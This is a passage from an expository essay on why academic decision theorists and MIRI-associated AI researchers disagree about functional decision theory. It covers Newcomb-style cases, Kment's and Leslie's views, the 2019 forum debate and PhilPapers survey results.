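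Leslie denies that the man causes the second death, since the double throws the second stone. But the man can ensure it, because if he threw a stone, his double would throw one too. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation". He insists that the man has more than evidence about what his double will do, since anyone who wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe need only kill one in his own. Unlike causation, quasi-causation goes both ways, so the double also quasi-causes the man's throw.

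Quasi-causation can also work backwards in time, if the replica acts first. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, a Professor Laplace has predicted one person's choices correctly 20,000 times, even though the person often tried to choose at random at the last moment. Leslie supposes that the professor has a computer model of the person and the surroundings, including the boxes, which runs faster than real life. If the person takes both boxes, this quasi-causes the model to have already done the same. The professor will have seen this and left the opaque box empty, so the person should take only the opaque box.

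This is very close to subjunctive dependence. Leslie also answers the argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. His answer concerns a twin dilemma against a computer replica, where the prizes are minutes of freedom from prison.

| | The other confesses | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| You do not | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Confessing earns 1,000 extra minutes in each column. Leslie then replaces the replica with an actor who tries to imitate the person and occasionally fails. The person's choice now causes the actor's, but the table is the same. If the actor fails 8% of the time, confessing yields 0.92 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 1,001,000 = 81,000 minutes on average, and not confessing yields 0.92 × 1,000,000 = 920,000. Nobody should confess against the actor, so the table alone cannot show that anyone should confess against the replica.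 The argument from the table works only if the two choices are unconnected.

A causal decision theorist will agree about the actor but say that the replica is different, because there the two choices are causally unconnected. Leslie appeals to judgement in reply. He asks the reader to imagine waving her arms in fantastic ways for hours while the replica on the screen copies every gesture. He presumes that she would not then reach for the button marked as worth only a thousand minutes if both press it.

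Leslie's account differs from FDT in how it treats imperfect replicas. He holds that quasi-causation comes in degrees, and that a computer which errs 8% of the time because its model is crude deserves as much attention as one that errs 8% of the time because of an irregular power supply. Following a remark of Lewis's, he counts any other person in the same predicament as a rough replica, and he thinks this makes his argument relevant to everyday prisoner's dilemmas. An FDT agent has to ask why the other person's choices tend to match her own, and ignores the tendency if it comes from a shared upbringing rather than shared reasoning. Leslie requires only that the other person be some sort of replica, so his advice for ordinary people is closer to EDT's.

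Leslie's basic claim also depends on what we hold fixed when we suppose that the man had acted differently. On Lewis's account of conditionals, we keep the past the same up to the last moment, then imagine a small violation of the laws of nature that changes his choice. Changing his double's choice too would take a second violation, which would be a larger departure from the real world, so the double would presumably act as before and the symmetry would break. Leslie instead holds the symmetry fixed, so both men act differently.

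### Deterministic twins

In his essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, describes a case where two agents cannot choose differently. The first agent is a deterministic computer program that cares only about its own money. Someone copies it, puts the copy far away, and gives both exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The payoffs match those of the twin dilemma, so under CDT the program should take the $1,000.

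In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can point out that the predictor is sometimes wrong. In Carlsmith's case, both programs run the same code on the same input, so one cannot send the money while the other keeps it. The extra $1,000 from keeping the money, according to CDT, depends on a combination of choices that will never occur. Carlsmith concludes that CDT is wrong and that an agent can in some sense control events it does not causally affect, including past ones. Two readers of Bentham's Bulldog's post cited the case, and one found it more convincing than Newcomb's problem.

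In notes addressed to Carlsmith, Soares disagrees that he personally can control the past. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future in front of each of its instances. He compares this to someone who uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and then bets on the answer. If another person later does a longer calculation that includes the same step, it would be odd to say that the later calculation caused the bet. Soares and Carlsmith still agree about what the program should do, but Soares's version depends on a single procedure with several instances, whereas Carlsmith's example needs only two machines that cannot differ.

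### Betting on the past

Ahmed has devised cases that raise similar problems for CDT without a twin or predictor. Boris Kment, a philosopher at Princeton, discusses one of them in detail in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He wants a theory that gets both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases right.

An agent can raise her arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together make it inevitable that she keeps her arm down. She is certain that determinism is true and that she has no influence on the past or the laws.

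| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she keeps her arm down, the past and the laws made this inevitable, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. Ahmed and Kment think she should obviously keep it down. Kment compares raising it to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

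A CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect P. If P has probability p, raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising it is better by $9 whatever p is, so she raises it and is certain to lose a dollar. As in Newcomb's problem, one act pays more in each column of the payoff table, but an agent who chooses it ends up in the worse column. But here a causal decision theorist cannot complain that somebody has set out to reward irrational people.

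One way to avoid this problem is to change which facts stay fixed when the agent imagines acting differently. The calculation above follows Lewis in keeping the past as it was and allowing a small break in the laws. Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws and let the past differ slightly. On that view, if the agent had raised her arm, yesterday's universe would have been one that led to her raising it, and P would have been false. CDT then recommends keeping the arm down.

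Kment shows that the problem returns when he rewords the bet to concern what the laws, whatever they may be, imply about one particular state of the universe, the one that actually obtained yesterday. If the agent keeps the laws fixed when she imagines her options, she also keeps fixed what they imply about that state. She then has no more influence over the new proposition than she had over P, so a CDT agent again raises her arm and loses a dollar. Kment credits Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren with another case that has the same effect.

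Yudkowsky and Soares made the related complaint that under determinism a CDT agent, like an FDT agent, has to imagine something that could not have happened. Ahmed's cases make this complaint more concrete by showing an agent who loses money because of what she chooses to imagine. An FDT agent would presumably keep her arm down. If the past and the laws determine what she does, they do so through the function she runs, so she cannot suppose a different output while holding P fixed.

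### When should an agent treat her act as evidence?

Kment's solution gives up the idea that an agent should look for the act with the best effects. To evaluate an act, she should instead consider possible situations in which she does it and every fact that her decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is. She should also assume that the act is compatible with those facts, so that at least one such situation is possible.

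The results depend on whether the unaffected facts already determine what she will do. If they do, only one act is compatible with them, so assuming that raising her arm is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she raises it, and she should follow EDT. If they leave her choice open, both acts are compatible with them, so the assumption tells her nothing and she should follow CDT. An agent who does not know which is the case should average the two assessments, with weights that depend on her confidence that her act is already determined.

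In Ahmed's case, the agent is certain of determinism, so she follows EDT and keeps her arm down. In Newcomb's problem, her choice depends on the weight, w, that she gives the EDT assessment. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate either way and that w is the same for both acts. One-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT. She should therefore one-box if w × $979,000 is more than (1 − w) × $1,000, which is true when w is above about one in a thousand. So with the usual prizes, someone who takes determinism at all seriously should take one box. Kment accepts that his account conflicts with the principle that an agent should never choose a dominated act, but argues that there are independent reasons to restrict that principle.

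On Kment's account, the program in Carlsmith's example should send the money if it knows that it is deterministic. So should an agent who knows that she and her distant twin are deterministic duplicates. Kment reaches FDT's verdict in a case where Spohn's argument no longer works, without having to say what an algorithm is.

His agreement with FDT ends when the agent can already see how things stand. In transparent Newcomb, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the two full boxes, and when the agent can see the bomb, both recommend Right, so any average of them does too. Someone certain that her act is determined must also follow EDT when its advice is bad by FDT's standards. For example, she will pay the blackmailer who writes about termites, because paying is evidence that her house has none.

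Williamson and Sandgren make a smaller repair. They argue that Ahmed's cases expose a fault in the conditionals that causal decision theorists usually rely on, not in CDT itself. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* changes how the agent works out what would happen, so that imagining another act does not involve imagining that the laws fail. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* has the agent disregard some conditionals as irrelevant to deliberation. Both proposals aim to give the sensible answer in bets like Ahmed's while preserving the reasons for two-boxing. They remove the embarrassment that Yudkowsky and Soares pointed to, but bring CDT no closer to FDT's verdicts about predictors.

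### Is "causal" the right word?

An underlying question in this debate is what CDT says. In the best-known form of the theory, which Kment calls counterfactual decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by what would happen if she did it. That formula does not mention causes. Kocurek notes that some philosophers therefore use "counterfactual" instead of "causal", and cites John Collins, Brian Hedden and Dmitri Gallow. Collins argued in the 1990s that "causal decision theory" is a misnomer.

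Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) treats causal decision theory (CDT) and counterfactual decision theory as rivals that can disagree. Suppose two gardeners each turn on a tap, and either tap alone would fill a pond. Each gardener arguably helps cause the pond to fill, but it would have filled without her. If turning on the tap costs her $1, CDT may count the full pond in favour of doing so, while counterfactual decision theory favours saving the dollar. Hedden thinks she should save the dollar. He also argues that under determinism, if an agent had acted differently, the past or the laws would have been different, although she cannot cause them to be different. Gallow replied in 2024 that the founders of CDT had meant the counterfactual theory all along, so Hedden was defending CDT, not replacing it.

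If the theory is about what would happen, its advice depends on which conditionals a person accepts. With this in mind, Schwarz told Yudkowsky and Soares that, on one reading of their paper, FDT is a special case of CDT. He added that they could then fairly object to the label "causal", since their conditionals do not follow causal dependence, and he credited Collins with essentially the same point.

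Leslie's view is a counterfactual decision theory with unusual conditionals, a description that fits him better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares. He asks what would happen if a man with a double threw a stone, and answers that the double would throw one too. FDT resembles this view in the twin dilemma and the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not in blackmail cases. Schwarz thought that FDT could not be read as a theory of this kind in those cases, because it may evaluate refusing to pay by scenarios in which nobody refuses. A philosopher who accepted every conditional Leslie needs would still have a reason to pay the blackmailer.

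### Philosophers at AI companies

One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post objected to counting only people who publish in philosophy journals. The commenter said that the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant number of them accept some form of FDT. This is hard to check because the commenter named no one, and the mistake about Levinstein is a reason to rely on each philosopher's own statements.

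Carlsmith does not endorse FDT in his essay, which he published while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He joined the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. He is confident that CDT is wrong but unsure what should replace it. He thinks better of EDT than most philosophers do, but suspects that an attractive version of it would have the agent follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to if she set aside some of what she now knows. He has reservations about this idea, but does not think it a decisive objection that such an agent, like an FDT agent, will sometimes knowingly take a smaller payoff.

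Whether Carlsmith's suggestion counts as a theory like FDT depends partly on how one sorts theories. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which included Carlsmith, one participant suggested that people around MIRI might sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher might sort them into two. Carlsmith's suggestion is a form of EDT under the philosopher's sorting, but under MIRI's it is closer to Dai's updateless theory, from which FDT partly descends.

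## Why do AI safety researchers and academic decision theorists disagree so persistently?

In a November 2019 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who did research and outreach at MIRI, why MIRI's decision theory had so few supporters in universities. The reader quoted Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, who had said that the writing on functional, timeless and updateless decision theory was less precise and rigorous than the work on causal and evidential decision theory. She could not tell whether it contained a rival to those theories or only intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

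Shlegeris answered that he was not sure what was going on. He had read MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms, thought he understood them, and found them unpersuasive, but he admitted that disagreeing with the most obvious experts is always tricky. The discussion that followed produced most of the explanations that either side has offered.

### Do they ask different questions?

Shlegeris was drawn to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that the two groups mostly disagree about what decision theory is for. Shlegeris wanted to know how to write down a decision theory that would have good results if he built an intelligent agent that used it. He added that philosophers were often ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cared about. But he suspected Christiano was being too charitable to the philosophers, and asked whether sceptics really agreed that nobody should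 build a CDT agent.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, replied that he did agree. He was sympathetic to CDT, but he did not want anyone to build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends, and he knew of no CDT supporter who did. His reason was much the same as the one Schwarz gave in his engineer example. CDT judges the decision to build a machine by its effects, and a one-boxing machine does better against a predictor who will later examine it, so CDT recommends building that machine, as do EDT and FDT.

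Garfinkel concluded that academics and AI safety researchers were using "decision theory" to mean different things: academics meant a criterion of rightness, and researchers usually meant a decision procedure. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), he illustrated the difference with an agent who faces a perfect predictor and can have brain surgery before the prediction that guarantees she will take one box. CDT favours the surgery, because it causes box B to be full. But when she then takes one box, she acts wrongly by CDT's standard, since taking both would have paid $1,000 more. Declining the surgery would also be wrong, so she must break CDT's rule at least once. CDT's defenders know this, and Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that people would sometimes be better off irrational.

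Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications, rejected the idea that the two groups were asking different questions. He argued that what makes a decision good is the same for brains and machines, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. Garfinkel agreed, but said that he was distinguishing a standard for judging decisions from a method for making them, not people from machines. Bensinger answered that MIRI's researchers also cared mainly about the standard. They had called their theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns an agent's outputs, not the steps that lead to them.

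Bensinger also denied that MIRI's reason for studying decision theory was a fear that someone would build CDT into a machine. He thought the strange behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend shows that people misunderstand something basic about decisions. The choice of theory would also matter to people if engineers learned to copy minds into computers, because people could then face real prisoner's dilemmas with copies of themselves.

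This explains why the argument from success did not persuade academics, who never expected the rational act to be the one that comes from the most profitable disposition. But it does not explain why Bensinger and Garfinkel, who were both discussing the standard for a rational act, still disagreed about it.

### What would a CDT agent build?

Even the agreement about engineering is limited. Shlegeris remarked that a CDT agent choosing a decision theory for an AI would pick "son of CDT", which is neither CDT nor an updateless theory like Dai's.

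Suppose a CDT engineer designs an AI on Monday. If a predictor will read its code on Tuesday, the engineer writes a program that takes one box. Now suppose a different predictor modelled the engineer the Friday before, worked out what she would write, and filled or emptied box B accordingly. Nothing she writes on Monday can affect that box, so she adds an exception that makes the AI take both boxes when the prediction is older than the code. An FDT engineer would write a program that takes one box in both cases, because the Friday predictor modelled her decision function.

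Bensinger thought this counted heavily against CDT, because by CDT's own standards an agent should replace it with a patchwork of rules about dates. He also argued that CDT is attractive because its followers never knowingly make things worse for themselves, and an agent who adopts the replacement gives that up. He saw no reason for her not to adopt an updateless theory instead.

Garfinkel answered that an ugly procedure is not evidence against the standard that recommends it. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it tells people not to be guided by it, and they do not usually think this refutes utilitarianism, for example.

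Bensinger and Garfinkel also disagreed about how someone who adopted the successor theory would behave. Bensinger imagined a woman who adopts it at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote with a group whose members all benefit if enough of them turn out. He said she would cooperate to the extent that the group had come to think alike after she turned 20, for instance during a summer together, but not to the extent that they thought alike because they had grown up together. Garfinkel doubted that she would cooperate in either case, because changing herself does not cause anyone else to vote. He seems to be right, unless she influenced the others to think as she does.

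By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel was less sure that the theories agree about what to build. He still thought they all favour machines that take one box and cooperate with their own copies, but he accepted that they might differ where cooperation has no causal basis. The remaining difference concerns links that existed before the designer started work, such as the link with the distant twin.

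### Minds and algorithms

Shlegeris also thought philosophers disagreed with him about functionalism and about how far mathematical intuitions should guide philosophical ones. He borrowed a contrast from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's writing on quantum mechanics. Some people think the equations are real and tables and chairs are fuzzy approximations, while others think the tables and chairs are real and the equations are tools. Shlegeris guessed that academic decision theorists were in the second group. Someone who thinks of herself as an equation may find it natural that her choice determines what every instance of the equation does.

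Others have traced the dispute to whether people identify with their algorithm or their body. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, Bensinger tested this against a survey of professional philosophers. Among decision theorists, 67% accepted or leaned towards the psychological view of personal identity, on which a person survives as long as her mental life continues, compared with 44% of philosophers generally. When asked whether someone would survive if a digital copy replaced her brain, 42% of decision theorists said yes and 8% said she would die, compared with 28% and 54% of philosophers in comparable departments.

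Bensinger concluded that either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists have not followed their own view of identity to its logical end. The percentages are rough, since only 18 decision theorists answered the question about identity and only 12 the one about uploading, but they are the opposite of what the explanation would lead us to expect. This may be because a person can believe that she would survive as a computer program and still believe that she cannot affect what another copy of the program did yesterday. Neal, for example, relies on functionalism in his argument for taking one box, and he defends CDT.

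### Is there a fact about which choice is rational?

Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* is mainly about a deeper disagreement, between realists, who roughly think there are some things people should do or believe, and anti-realists, who think there are not. He observed that many people in the rationality community call themselves anti-realists and yet argue about which decision theory is correct. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, then no decision theory is correct, and the argument reminded him of an atheist following debates about which god is the true one.

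One of Garfinkel's examples illustrates a purely normative disagreement. A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure from those years exactly balances the torture, and the lollipop makes the total slightly positive. A decision theorist who favours maximising expected value says he should accept, while one who favours avoiding risk says he should refuse. They agree about every probability and every feeling the man might have, so Garfinkel thinks they can only be disagreeing about a further fact, namely what the man should do.

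The two sides may disagree partly because they use "rational" to mean different things. A reader of a 2023 post by omnizoid asked him to state the disagreement without that word. Both sides agree that FDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem, that CDT agents do better once somebody has blackmailed them, and that FDT agents receive fewer threats. Another reader suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". Defenders of CDT are then asking which act is most useful now, while defenders of FDT are asking which general way of deciding is most useful and what it would recommend here. These are different questions, so both sides may be right.

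Some writers accept this result. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. Another participant in the 2019 discussion suspected that no standard of rational choice can satisfy all our intuitions, and compared this to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system based on ranked preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In a reply to *Realism and Rationality*, a reader added that an anti-realist can still use the word "should" as shorthand, just as a physicist can say that two things happened at the same time, leaving out the frame of reference, without contradicting Einstein.

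Garfinkel, who did not firmly call himself a realist, thought it more natural to drop one of the intuitions than to stop believing in a correct standard. Similarly, someone who learns that maximising happiness can occasionally require torture usually gives up either the principle that we should maximise happiness or the principle that torture is always wrong, but still believes that some acts are wrong.

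PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official figures from the 2020 survey that Bensinger used, show 62% of philosophers accepting or leaning towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. That fits the suggestion that the two communities start from different assumptions, although a person can be a realist about morality without being one about rational choice. But neither realism nor anti-realism commits someone to a particular decision theory. A realist could hold that the correct standard is to act as the most successful lifelong procedure would have one act, and Garfinkel described such a standard himself. An anti-realist could simply prefer the $1,000. Carlsmith, who favours one-boxing, says that when he imagines facing the boxes, he is deciding what to do and does not feel he is asking which choice is truly rational. Two anti-realists can still decide differently, so the practical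 disagreement remains, though realism affects whether people expect an argument to settle it.

### How much does a strange case prove?

Garfinkel preferred CDT's standard to an updateless one because of a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse". It is closely related to Guaranteed Payoffs, and an updateless agent breaks both in the bomb case. He acknowledged that CDT has the opposite fault of being self-effacing, and no standard can avoid both faults. Breaking the principle seemed more serious to him, but he said he did not know how to argue for this beyond reporting his intuition.

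Bensinger asked what gives such an intuition its weight. It might stand in for a reason that nobody has found yet, which he thought acceptable. It might express something people value for its own sake, but he doubted that the satisfaction of feeling causally effective could outweigh large real benefits. Or it might reflect the principle's usefulness, but he denied that the principle is useful, because agents who follow updateless theories get more of what they want overall.

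He also suggested that CDT appeals to people because they like to feel that they are not slaves to their theory or to a predictor, and that they are getting away with something by taking the extra money. He thought this feeling comes from seeing oneself as outside the physical world. In his view, someone who regards her brain as a rule-governed system will be as relaxed about an occasional bad outcome as the designer of a factory robot that works 99% of the time. He thought defenders of CDT, in turn, suspect FDT's supporters of magical thinking.

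Each side explains away the other's intuition, which is probably one reason the disagreement persists. But the evidence does not show that philosophers trust odd cases while AI researchers trust results. Bensinger said that the two groups differ only in how much weight they give to the same kinds of consideration. He also appealed to people's reactions to a case, as MacAskill did with his bomb example. He suggested changing the stakes of Newcomb's problem so that taking both boxes yields $100, while taking one yields $100,000 and saves the life of the chooser's child. He expected that more people would then find one-boxing appealing, and he was probably right.

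### How MIRI presented the theory

People on MIRI's side have accepted much of the blame for the theory's reception. Shlegeris guessed that Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were "completely legitimate". Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper was poorly placed in context because it was written by AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He also said that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in as much effort as he would have liked. Garfinkel added that supporters of FDT confused academic readers by switching between the claim that an algorithm performs well and the claim that a principle is correct.

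Dai thinks the trouble lay in MIRI's claim that FDT was a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a LessWrong post, he suggests that this "mispositioned" the theory, and that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by arguing that the updateless approach had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. In his view, philosophers used to have one major open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem, and now have many more. He was no longer sure that his own theory was on the right track.

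One of his puzzles weakens the claim that CDT agents would want to change theories. Suppose that most of a population follows an updateless theory, a few people follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from Topper's simulation, two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while her partner gets 1. If 90% of the population is updateless, those agents do best to cooperate, earning 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 on average. If they all defected, they would earn 4. The CDT agents defect and earn an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A CDT agent would lose about 3 points by converting, so she has good reason not to.

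Dai asked on what basis anyone could call the updateless theory an advance if CDT agents have no wish to adopt it. One commenter was not troubled by this, arguing that it is always an advantage to be mistaken for someone whose choices match other people's, just as it is to be able to cheat when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. But this reply does not explain why the updateless theory should count as an advance.

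Dai's list also includes people's selfish concern for themselves as opposed to their copies, and the danger that agents will race to commit themselves before thinking about what others will do. He also lists his theory's assumption that agents can read their own source code, which leaves it unclear how humans should reason about their links with one another. He thought most of these problems were wide open. A researcher working on a mathematical theory of agents disagreed. She said that her field had made considerable progress and that it supported the intuition behind Dai's theory, though not any of the early attempts to state it exactly.

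Dai soon commented under the post that the criticism was probably unfair to MIRI. He did not think he had objected to the framing when MIRI sent him drafts. In the early days the updateless approach looked like a clear advance, because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the new problems it raised would stay open.

A more modest presentation might well have won FDT more readers, but there is some evidence that it would not have persuaded many of them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* was open about the theory's gaps, and even its first author never believed the theory. Gauthier and McClennen wrote in the discipline's style and cited its literature, but most philosophers rejected their views too.

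### Who counts as an expert?

Critics sometimes treat decision theorists' rejection of FDT as evidence against it. In 2023, omnizoid argued that if 99.9% of the people who seriously study a topic agree, someone who disagrees should suspect their own reasoning. In 2026, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, he expanded the argument, saying that almost all decision theorists reject FDT, while many beginners who hear about Newcomb's problem are drawn to something like it. He thinks FDT's supporters need to explain why people stop finding such a view attractive once they know more.

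Some replied that omnizoid had counted the wrong people, because many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, but this is hard to assess because they name nobody. A reader of the 2023 post made a stronger reply by comparing the field to a large financial market, where mistaken prices tend not to last because anyone who spots one can profit by correcting it. The reader argued that the study of Newcomb-like problems has too few specialists, and too little at stake, for its consensus to deserve similar trust. omnizoid answered that philosophers with doctorates have a huge incentive to produce original work, and that none of them had endorsed FDT.

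His answer has some force, since a young philosopher who made FDT respectable would probably gain a reputation for it. But he also says that experts reject the theory even after considering it at length, and few besides Schwarz, MacAskill and Kocurek have published such a rejection. Many of the others probably reject FDT because they already accept CDT, so their opinions are not independent judgements of it.

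Academic decision theorists' view of CDT still deserves some weight, because they formed it after decades of argument about the same cases. The specialists who already accept one-boxing may be the most informative group. They agree with FDT's best-known verdict, but those who have published on the subject have mostly preferred EDT, a revised form of causal theory, or a theory of dispositions.

### What do philosophers think about Newcomb's problem?

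The latest PhilPapers survey is from 2020. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take part, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages below include those who accepted or leaned towards each answer, and exclude the 714 who skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough.

| Group | Number who answered | One box | Two boxes |
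|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Decision theorists in departments like those surveyed in 2009 | 22 | 23% | 73% |

Most of the remaining respondents were undecided or gave some other answer. Bensinger, who thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong", looked for fields whose answers he considered better. Only specialists in aesthetics (14 respondents) and in Greek and Roman philosophy (17) favoured one-boxing. Among 18 philosophers of computing and information, 22% chose one box and 50% chose two, so there is no sign that familiarity with computers leads philosophers to one-box.

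Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about FDT, and their numbers don't measure its popularity, because EDT and Spohn's causal theory also recommend one-boxing. But an FDT supporter given the usual description of the problem takes one box, and only about 10 of the 48 decision theorists did, which puts a rough upper limit on FDT's support among them. The 35 or so who chose both boxes were almost certainly not followers of FDT, whether or not they had heard of it.

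A person's answer also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Schwarz reports that few of his one-boxing students were evidentialists, and that many would take one box even if both were transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that case, while FDT recommends taking one, so many beginners who one-box in the survey may be sympathetic to something like FDT. This is probably less common among specialists, but nobody can tell without asking them about the transparent version.

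Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey fits the claim that views change with expertise. Of 217 undergraduates, 40 favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while of 931 academic philosophers, 198 favoured one and 292 favoured two. Bentham's Bulldog takes such a pattern to mean that study exposes the weaknesses of the beginner's view. It could equally arise if the students who find two-boxing convincing are the ones who enjoy decision theory and make a career of it. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same students from their first encounter with Newcomb's problem into the profession.
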